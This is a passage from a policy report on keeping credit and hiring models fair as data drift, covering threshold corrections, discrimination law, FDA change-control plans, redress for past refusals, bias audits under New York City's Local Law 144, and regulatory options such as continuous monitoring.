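Some deployers adjust the model's outputs instead of changing the model. The tool that Narla tested sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise the rates of positive predictions. Deployers can add it to a model that a vendor controls, which makes it tempting when they are in a hurry.

The results depended heavily on the size of the original gap. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it had exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. In one model of farm-business loans, a gap between types of business grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

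Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured or fitted the correction. When the analysis left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, a model of student performance, the gap widened from 24 points to 36 when the tool chose its thresholds using the same records that trained the model. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to under 1 point.

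Five of the 14 large-gap cases use the same law school data, so these counts rest on fewer datasets than cases. Narla also tested no cases with gaps between 9 and 21 points, a range that includes the lender's 18-point gap. The lender's launch gap of 5 points would have been near the range where the correction usually backfired.

A correction can bring groups close to parity and still be a poor repair. One consumer-loan model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. It had previously flagged under 4%, and about 20% actually defaulted. Part of the rise came from a change in what the thresholds aimed to maximise, so the fairness constraint may not be the only cause. Still, a lender that reported only the ratio would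 have presented a large increase in refusals as a success.

### Legal limits on treating groups differently

Separate thresholds use each person's group to make the decision, which is what discrimination law restricts most strictly. In the US, section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if the purpose is to remove a disparity. It is not settled whether every score from a hiring model counts as a "test", but an employer would be unwise to rely on that doubt.

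John proposes adjusting credit cut-offs by demographic group to maintain parity after drift. A US lender that did this by race would risk a lawsuit. Lenders have no equivalent to the provision on test scores, but a lower cut-off for one racial group would still be disparate treatment of another under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The federal retreat from disparate impact doesn't affect disparate treatment claims.

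By analogy with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it is legally safer to replace a model for future applicants than to overturn results that people have already received. In that case, New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without a strong basis in evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. It also accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it.

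EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The equality directives leave it to member states to adopt or permit such measures, so a private lender would need a basis in national law. The EU's Court of Justice has also kept the exception narrow in employment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. An automatic bonus for every member of a group would be hard to defend under that case law. Article 4a of the AI Act lets deployers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't expressly permit them to use ethnicity to decide individual applications, and relying on it to do so would be risky.

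In Great Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate. The employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be proportionate. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then used positive action to choose among them. An employer that uses a hiring model with a pass mark risks making the same mistake, because two people above the mark may have very different scores.

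Section 158, which covers services such as lending, is broader but still requires proportionate means. Outreach to group B, or help with applications, would be easier to justify than a lower cut-off. The lender can still measure results by group and choose between models on that basis, as long as the chosen model applies one rule to everyone. In the United States, even that choice could be challenged, so the lender should record its business reasons as well as the effect on groups.

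### Testing and recording the repair

The quickest test is to run the old and new models on the same recent applicants. Suppose the lender does this with 120 applicants from group B, three months' worth. The new model approves 14 people the old one refused and refuses 4 the old one approved. If the two models had the same underlying approval rate for group B, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This test needs far fewer people than comparing one quarter's applicants with the next, because each person serves as their own control.

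A change in approvals does not show whether the extra borrowers will repay. To find out, the lender needs to test the repair on older applications with known outcomes, which it must keep out of the training data, and then run a limited launch. It should check each group's figures as well as the gap between groups, and start monitoring on the first day, since a repair can fail immediately, as several of Narla's did.

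The record should include the date of the alarm and the data that triggered it, the diagnosis, the repairs the lender rejected and why, the test results, both model versions and the name of whoever approved the change. It should also include an estimate of when the problem began, because an alarm always comes after the problem starts. With CUSUM, the usual estimate is the last time the score was zero.

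### Approving updates in advance

Much of this work can be planned before anything goes wrong. The most developed model for doing so comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a significant change to an authorised device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission and can later make them without asking again. The plan must have three parts:

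- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes and says how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software or people will carry them out.
- **A modification protocol** sets out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedures for each change.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and the combined effect of all of them.

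The protocol must require the manufacturer to record a failed test and leave the change out, unless the cause is unrelated to the plan. Tests should compare the new version with both the original device and the current version, to guard against a slow decline through many small updates. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs new authorisation.

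In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer's data represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, sex and age, including intersections of these groups. It also asks how the manufacturer will notice changes in subpopulations and whether it has criteria for rolling back an update. But manufacturers propose their own pass marks, and the guidance sets no maximum performance gap between groups.

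The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It dropped references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group. Brown and Szewczyk's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), still includes unintended bias and monitoring for changes in subpopulation performance. Anyone borrowing the 2024 wording on race should check it against the newer text.

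Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that its update had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and to perform no worse than the earlier version in each subgroup, within a set margin. The subgroup requirement guards against updates that harm a group, but a device that already served one group badly could pass without improving.

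Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Public information about patient groups is also limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 26 of 168 device summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity.

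The idea partly suits credit. A lender could state in advance that it will retrain the same type of model every year on specified data, and that it will not launch a version that lowers the impact ratio below 0.85 or refuses more of either group's creditworthy applicants than the launch model did. In the EU, such a plan could also keep the retraining from counting as a substantial modification, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how detailed the plan must be.

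Three differences weaken the comparison with medicine. A device maker can test its product against a reference diagnosis for every patient in a study, but a lender doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before it takes effect, whereas EU providers of credit models assess their own. And an FDA plan permits changes but doesn't require them. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, says that current frameworks provide no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifts. A lender's plan should therefore specify which results require the lender to act, as well as which updates it may make.

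Changes to hiring systems are harder to approve in advance. The outcome is often a manager's rating, which may be biased, and an employer may hire too few people in a year to test a new version for each group. A plan could still cover narrow changes, such as refreshing a list of job titles, but the evidence would seldom justify approving a retrained model in advance.

### Putting past decisions right

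Repairing the model helps future applicants but not those already refused. In the four months before the alarm, the lender refused about 700 people, 96 of them from group B. About 240 of the 700 would have repaid, but the lender can't tell which. It also can't identify the people harmed by drift, because the model treated every file exactly as it would have at launch.

The most practical answer is to run all 700 files through the repaired model and offer a fresh decision to anyone it would approve. Covering both groups avoids favouring one of them, and the lender doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity to do it. Some people will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, and a new offer won't repay the extra cost. Employers face a further difficulty, because offering a job to someone wrongly rejected may mean taking it from someone else. This is close to the situation in *Ricci*.

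Redress can be slow, as the DUO case shows. The unfairness there came from the agency's selection criteria, with no sign of drift, but people harmed by drift would also need to be found and compensated. In 2024 the Dutch government set aside €61 million to refund about 10,000 current and former students, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* reported that €14 million of this was for running the scheme. The refunds could take several years because DUO was calculating each one individually.

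Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that the government later added compensation of up to €2,000 each for the unjustified home visits, covering checks between 2012 and 2023. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that the second scheme has a budget of €80 million, half of it for administration, and may run until 2030. It will also pay some students who had broken the rules, because the discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful. DUO has poor records for about 1,000 people whose grants it cut, and they have to come forward themselves.

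Missing records also limited redress for Black kidney patients in the United States. Patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below a set level. The usual formula included race and could overestimate Black patients' kidney function, which delayed their start. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that a 2022 rule removed race from the calculation for new registrations but did not help people already on the list. Transplant centres also had to restore lost waiting time to eligible Black patients. At one centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 such patients. Only 109 got time back, 2.7 years on average, while 104 lacked the laboratory records needed. Another 26 had already received a transplant, and nine had died.

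That remedy was open only to Black patients because the old formula had used race explicitly, so the centres knew which patients it had disadvantaged. The lender's model never used applicants' group, which is another reason to reopen every refusal.

Both cases favour a scheme that starts from the organisation's own records and doesn't wait for people to apply. The lender can do this only if it still has the refused files. In the United States, Regulation B requires creditors to keep most consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The lender's first full repayment results take two years, so if it deleted files as soon as the rule allowed, it would have about a month to discover a faulty score before it began losing the earliest files.

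## Auditing a system whose data keep changing

To establish how a model treated a particular set of people, an auditor needs the same dated logs and refused files that a lender needs for redress. An audit result applies only to one version of a model, with one cut-off, used on one population over one period. The statement "the model is fair" omits these details. A finding about the example lender should read more like "From January to September, version 1 approved 60% of group A's applicants and 55% of group B's, an impact ratio of 0.92."

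### How a yearly figure hides a bad quarter

Suppose the downturn begins in October and each group sends the same number of applications every month. The lender spends nine months at its launch approval rates and three at the downturn's. Over the whole year:

- Group A: (9 × 60% + 3 × 58%) ÷ 12 = 59.5%
- Group B: (9 × 55% + 3 × 40%) ÷ 12 = 51.25%

The impact ratio for the full year is 0.86, just above the 0.85 at which the lender would start a review. It is 0.92 for the first nine months and 0.69 for the last quarter. All three figures are correct, so a client that chooses the audit period can determine whether the reported ratio falls above or below the lender's threshold.

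A rolling average lags behind changes in the data. If the lender recalculates the ratio every month over the latest twelve months, the ratio falls below 0.85 in the fourth month of the downturn and below 0.8 only in the seventh.

Pooling data across periods can also create a gap between groups that existed in no single period. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from both groups in the first half of the year and 40% from both in the second. If group A sends 80% of its applications in the first half and group B sends 80% of its applications in the second, their yearly approval rates are 56% and 44%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.79, although the lender approved both groups at the same rate in each half.

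Shorter periods give noisier estimates. With 360 applications a month from group A and 40 from group B, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.55 to 0.86 for the last quarter and 0.79 to 0.94 for the full year. The auditor should report both, and should also compare group B with itself over time. Its approval rate fell from 55% of 360 applicants in the first three quarters to 40% of 120 in the last, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. That figure holds only if the auditor fixed the periods in advance, for example as calendar quarters, because a search for the worst three months in a year of data will find a low period even when nothing has changed.

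### Evidence to request and tests to repeat

| Evidence | What it lets the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Version history, with cut-offs and settings | Which model made each decision, and whether results changed on the date of an update |
| Dated log of every application, including refusals | Approval rates, impact ratios and the mix of files in any period |
| Baseline document | Which measures, groups and limits the lender chose before it saw the results |
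| Source of the group labels | Whether a new surname table or a change in who answers could explain a shift |
| The lender's own results by period | Whether its figures match the auditor's |
| Alarm record and what followed | How long the lender took to act, who decided, and why it dismissed any alarm |

An alarm record with no entries needs closer checking than one with many, because it may mean that nothing changed, that the threshold was too high, or that somebody switched the monitor off.

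The auditor should recalculate the main figures from the log instead of accepting the lender's totals. (Where the law restricts access to sensitive data, the lender may have to run the auditor's code itself.) Two further tests help to separate a change in the model from a change in the applicants:

1. Run the applications stored at launch through the current model. If any decision differs, somebody has changed the model or its settings, whatever the version history shows.
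2. Run recent applications through the launch version. In the downturn, it would approve 58% of group A and 40% of group B, just as the current model does, so the change lies in the applicants.

The auditor should also test the monitor. They can feed it the year's log and check that it raises the alarms the lender recorded. They can then change some of group B's approvals to refusals in a copy of the log and see how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. If the lender checks its figures continuously, the monitor should use a method that accounts for repeated checks.

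Auditors also need to measure error rates and calibration again, using loans old enough to have outcomes. The report should give the dates of those loans beside the results.

### When a finding lapses

Most audits expire on a date, if at all. But drift doesn't follow a calendar, so the auditor should also list events that end the finding, and choose ones the lender can observe. For the example lender, the finding could lapse when the first of these happens:

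- Twelve months pass from the end of the data, not from the date on the report.
- Anyone changes the model, its inputs or the cut-off.
- The lender starts using the model for a new product or region.
- Group B's share in the high score band falls below 42%, the level that corresponds to the lender's review limit.
- The monitor raises an alarm that the lender can't trace to a data fault within a month.

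In the downturn, group B's share falls to 20%, so the fourth condition would end the finding within weeks. Concept drift would not trigger that condition, so the date is still needed as a backup.

Once a finding has lapsed, nobody should cite the audit as evidence of how the system treats people now, though the lapse doesn't show that the system has become unfair. The auditor will usually have left by then, so the auditor's contract can require the lender to mark any published summary as lapsed.

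### Auditing outcomes and auditing the monitoring

DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, describes audits that range from checking governance documents to testing a system's outputs and inspecting its inner workings. For drift, the main choice is between auditing outcomes (how the system treated each group) and auditing the monitoring process (whether the deployer would notice a change and act on it).

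An outcome audit examines what matters to applicants and courts, and it relies less on the deployer's account of itself. But it covers only past decisions, and it needs many of them. Quarterly ratios would be almost entirely noise for an employer that hires thirty people a year.

A process audit can cover the months between outcome audits. In September, an outcome audit of the lender would have found a ratio of 0.92, which would have raised no concern. A process audit that month might have found that the lender tracked changes only for all applicants combined. The auditor could have warned that a downturn concentrated in group B would barely show in the combined figures.

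Process audits are weak because a company can have good paperwork and bad results. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme, which measure the company against its own goals. German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites research by Chris Hoofnagle showing that success in these assessments has little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. A lender that sets itself loose limits could likewise pass a process audit.

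Even an honest process audit can miss a problem. Suppose the lender uses the CUSUM monitor described earlier, with a threshold of 22 points, and the approval gap is 18 points in each of the three months to December. The running score at the end of the year is 19.5, so a process auditor would find a working monitor and no alarm, while an outcome auditor would find an approval ratio of 0.69 for the quarter. A deployer with enough decisions should therefore have both audits done together, so that the outcomes show whether the monitor's settings are adequate. A small employer, with fewer decisions, will learn more from the process audit.

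### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to require outcome audits on a fixed cycle. It prohibits screening candidates for jobs or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a web page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

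The auditor calculates impact ratios from a rate for each group. This rate is the share of the group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates, the share who score above the median of the whole sample. The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the intersections of the two, but not for age or disability. The summary must state how many people were left out of the calculation because their group was unknown. The auditor may exclude a group from the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

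The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to use a tool with a very low one. In one of the rules' examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, based on twelve people. Discrimination law might still prohibit using such a tool. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes employers' liability, under a test much like Title VII's, for AI tools that have a discriminatory impact.

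The choice of data matters most for drift.

| Data | When an employer may rely on it | How it can hide drift |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own past results | Whenever it has enough | Several years of data can swamp a bad quarter |
| Past results from several employers | If it contributed its own results, or has never used the tool | Other employers' results can swamp its own |
| Test data | If past results are too few for a "statistically significant" audit | The test cases may not resemble current applicants |

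The rules set no maximum age for past results, and one of their examples involves an employer that uses three years of data. If that employer had the example lender's approval rates, with the downturn in the last three of the 36 months, its published ratio would be 0.90. Pooling data across employers can also raise the published ratio. Suppose an employer with rates of 58% and 40% for the two groups supplied a tenth of each group's records, and the other employers in the pool all had rates of 60% and 55%. That employer could publish a ratio of 0.89. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law lets an audit exclude specific time periods if the summary discloses this.

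The median rule can also hide a change in the ratio of pass rates. Suppose a hiring test has a pass mark of 50 and equal numbers of applicants from two groups. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and they average 60 in one group and 55 in the other. The median across both groups is 57.5, and the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.67. The ratio of the two groups' pass rates is 0.82. If everyone's score then drops by ten points, the median drops by ten too, so the audit still reports 0.67. But the pass mark is still 50, so the ratio of pass rates falls to 0.62.

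The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, even if the data end months earlier. An employer could complete an audit in January using results up to the previous September and rely on it until the following January. If a downturn began in October, the tool could run for fifteen months without an audit that covered the downturn. The rules also don't expressly require a new audit when a vendor updates the tool.

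### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports on every audit that its six authors, two of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

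That gap does not prove that employers are breaking the law. As Gerchick and colleagues explain, employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as a covered tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues (2024) called this "null compliance" in *Null Compliance*, which reported an earlier search that found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates.

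Employers seem to have only partly followed the annual cycle. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found 2024 successors for 13. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they updated the audit's date without adding evidence about the intervening year. Others used newer data, sometimes mixed with old. The reports did not give version numbers or otherwise show whether the tool had changed, so even a real change in the ratios was hard to interpret.

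Employers or auditors also tended to overwrite the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The rules require the summary of the most recent audit to stay online until six months after the tool's last use, but they don't require an archive. Anyone who wants to compare one year with the next needs a saved copy of the earlier report.

About three-quarters of the reports used past results and 16% used test data. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about bias in practice. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data that produced equal selection rates for every group. Among the audits that used past results, several employers published what looked like the same underlying analysis, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named in the report.

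Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8, while in the larger collection 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are consistent because each audit reports many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing the sexes alone.

Missing group data makes all of these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

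Lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

An example in the city's rules has 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and 250 people of unknown race or sex. The reported impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but under these formulas it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the real audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

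### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the department that enforces the law, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcement (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints.

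In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department, which casts doubt on whether the low number of complaints indicates compliance.

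The department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.) The one-year limit is the law's only safeguard against drift. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking it, because a rejected candidate can see that an employer's web page has no audit, but not that a tool's results for one group have worsened since the last audit.

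The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the annual deadline. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, then took over the department. In April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). By November the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and WilmerHale's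 *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions.

These changes could lead to enforcement of the annual deadline, but they don't alter what an audit must contain. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees, and doesn't change the audit rules. Employers can still be penalized for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad result. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to about $547,000 for the missing audit, while one that published a ratio of 0.5 calculated from three-year-old data would owe nothing under the audit rules.

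### The charge of false assurance

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that earn a company credit for submitting to scrutiny but distract from the harm or even excuse it. New York's audits offer some support for this criticism. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when group data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case where it had failed one.

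Drift can make even a careful audit out of date. An auditor can do everything right in September, and by December the published ratio will mislead anyone who takes it as current.

Defenders of audits accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. The German Marshall Fund itself wants to improve audits rather than reduce them. It argues that auditors can test systems too complex for their makers to explain, and can expose problems so that they are corrected. It expects algorithmic audits to change technology companies as financial audits changed business in the last century. Auditors have also criticised the New York law from experience. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), from the audit firm Eticas, identifies problems with the law's data requirements, coverage of groups and impact ratios, and offers them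 as lessons for other cities and states.

The criticism itself may be the best evidence for the law's defenders, since researchers could expose random test data and recycled periods only because the law had forced employers to publish something. But this work took six people hundreds of hours, which no job applicant could spend.

Financial auditors work to settled standards, and the comparison with financial auditing is weaker where a system's auditors have none. The DRCF paper notes that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Even with standards, an audit would not be enough if nobody had to act on its findings. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit was independent and scathing, but the company promised to adopt only some of its proposals, and no mechanism existed to make it do more.

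Critics of Local Law 144 are right that a published ratio is weak evidence of how a tool treats applicants today, but its defenders are also right that abolishing the audits would leave outsiders with even less information. Much of the false assurance comes from what the summaries omit. Reporting the example lender's ratio by quarter, as 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.69, would show the drop in the last quarter and require no more data than reporting the annual figure of 0.86.

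## What regulators can require, and the case for and against

A regulator could require every audit summary to give figures by quarter. The DRCF suggested in 2022 that regulators could advise on when an audit is appropriate, such as before launch, at regular intervals or after someone raises a concern. Other options include requiring continuous monitoring, granting approvals that expire, and giving individuals a right of appeal without requiring anyone to monitor.

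### Five rules and one downturn

| Rule | Drift it catches | Drift it misses | Main costs, and who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest at fixed intervals | Drift large enough to show in the test period | Drift between tests, or hidden by earlier good months | Regular tests, for the deployer |
| Retest after set events | Drift that follows a listed event | Slow drift, and drift after events nobody listed | Watching for events and some tests, for the deployer |
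| Monitor continuously and report when figures cross a limit | Changes in files and approvals, within weeks or months | Concept drift, until outcomes arrive | Staff and group data, for the deployer; reading reports, for the regulator |
| Approvals that expire | Whatever the renewal test catches | Drift early in the term | Applications, for the deployer; reviews, for the regulator |
| Disclosure and appeal only | Almost none, though it can correct errors in single files | Almost all | Reviews, for the deployer; time and effort, for applicants |

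To compare their speed, suppose the example lender launches its model in January and the downturn begins in October. Each month, 360 people from group A and 40 from group B apply.

A yearly test would miss the downturn at first, because the January test would give the full-year impact ratio of 0.86, just above the lender's review limit. The next test would come a year later, fifteen months after the downturn began. If the rule required each yearly test to include quarterly figures, the first test would show the drop to 0.69, but only because the downturn began shortly before it. If the downturn had begun in February, nobody would have seen those figures until the following January. Random test dates would be harder to game than a fixed date, which lets a deployer choose a favourable period or approve more people just before the data close.

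Whether a rule triggers retesting after an event depends on how it defines the event. A rule triggered by a new model version would never apply, because the lender's model did not change. A rule based on the population stability index for all applicants would not apply either, because the index barely moves. The change in files would show by mid-October if measured for group B alone, and the lender would have enough decisions to test the approval gap by early January. An economic trigger is harder to write, because a downturn in a few trades may barely move the national unemployment rate. Firms can also split a large update into several small ones, none of which meets the definition.

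The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act include a broad trigger of this kind. When the European Commission's AI Office accepts binding commitments from a company, it can reopen the case after "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision, which could include a downturn. But the AI Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, so the power would not apply to the lender's credit model.

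With continuous monitoring, the CUSUM method described earlier would typically raise an alarm at the end of January, after four months. This delay doesn't depend on the time of year. A lender could evade the rule by setting a high threshold or dismissing alarms as data faults. The regulator could also receive too many reports. If 500 lenders each ran ten comparisons at the threshold used earlier, they would together send more than 1,000 false alarms a year. Requiring a report only after the lender has confirmed an alarm on new data would remove most of these, but would delay reports somewhat.

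A model whose approval expires has to stop, whereas one that misses a retest can keep running until somebody notices. The lender could still get round a one-year approval by applying for renewal in early October with data up to September, which would show a ratio of 0.92. The downturn would not show up in its data until the next application, a year later. A regulator with a backlog might also extend approvals automatically, and it would be under pressure to renew a system that many people relied on.

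Disclosure with appeal would probably never reveal the downturn. Refusals in group B rise from 18 to 24 a month, but if one in twenty refused applicants asks for a review, reviewers see only about nine files a month, about one of them from group B. Appeals do give people whose income is recorded wrongly a quick remedy, which monitoring does not. Firms can weaken appeals by giving stock explanations, or by claiming that a person made the decision and the software only helped.

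Colorado's 2026 act takes this approach but applies only to tools that "materially influence" a decision. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked whether the bar for that should be low or high. A high bar would make it easier for firms to argue that their tools fall outside the act.

For a lender of this size, continuous monitoring is the best of the five options, provided an outside test checks it from time to time. Appeals are useful alongside monitoring but would be a poor substitute for it.

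### Fixed limits or the deployer's own

A regulator that requires monitoring must decide who sets the limits. If the regulator sets a single numerical limit for all firms, a lender can't choose one so loose that it never has to act. Firms also know what is required of them, and the regulator can compare them.

But a lender can breach a fixed limit by chance. Suppose the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in every quarter. Only 120 people from group B apply to the example lender each quarter, so at its launch approval rates it would have more than a 20% chance of failing at least once a year, even if nothing had changed. During the downturn, it would pass nearly one quarter in ten by chance. A fixed limit could also tempt a lender to approve a few more people from group B at the end of each quarter, but discrimination law restricts deciding applications by group.

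Deployers that set their own limits can account for the size of the groups their systems affect and the harm at stake. But deployers with the most problems to hide also have the strongest incentive to set loose limits.

In a reasonable division of responsibility, the regulator would set the measure, the groups to compare, the period and the threshold at which the deployer must report. Crossing that threshold would start an inquiry but would not count as a breach. The deployer could set tighter limits, and each report would state the smallest change the deployer could reliably detect with the data.

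### Small deployers

Small firms have a good argument for an exemption, because monitoring costs don't fall in proportion to the number of customers and small firms' tests are less informative. A lender a tenth the size of the one in the example would receive four applications a month from group B. It would need about 31 months to detect the downturn with a single test of the approval gap, and the downturn might be over by then.

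The argument against concessions based on firm size is that an applicant refused by a small lender loses as much as one refused by a large bank. *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission to the Dutch senate by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, includes a joint statement by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions. The two networks accept that smaller firms need relief from disproportionate paperwork, but say that "safeguards should be calibrated to the risks posed by AI systems" and not to the size of the provider. They add that small and mid-sized firms make up the overwhelming majority of companies in Europe, so concessions based on size could weaken protection across the whole market.

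The EU's 2026 amendments extended some concessions to "small mid-caps". According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, these are companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover under €150 million. The concessions include simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, but they don't remove the duty to monitor. EDRi calls company size a "particularly problematic" proxy for risk. This criticism applies most strongly to software firms, because a company with thirty staff can score millions of applicants. The number of people a system assesses would be a better basis for relief than company size.

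Small lenders that use the same model can get round the shortage of data by combining their results. Ten of these lenders together have 40 applications a month from group B and can detect the downturn in about three months. The rule could excuse each lender from testing alone but require it to keep a log and send group totals to the provider, which would run the test. The provider would have to compare groups within each lender first, because combining results from lenders with different cut-offs could otherwise show a gap between groups that no single lender has. Monthly totals based on four people could also identify individuals, so the lenders would need to report less often or use software that adds up their figures without revealing any one lender's.

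### Whether monitoring should earn legal protection

A lender that monitors its model creates evidence that an applicant could use against it in court, so the law can penalise it for being more careful than a lender that never checks. Supporters of legal protection for test results want to remove this reason not to monitor. Opponents reply that a refused applicant has almost no other way to learn of a pattern in the lender's decisions, and that a firm could hide bad results by classifying them as protected tests.

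US lending law already has a narrow privilege for self-testing. Under Regulation B, a creditor can keep the results of some tests confidential, such as those that use trained testers posing as borrowers, if it takes corrective action when a test reveals a likely violation. The privilege doesn't cover information the creditor could get from its own loan files and records. Approval rates by group come from those files, so the privilege doesn't protect routine monitoring for drift.

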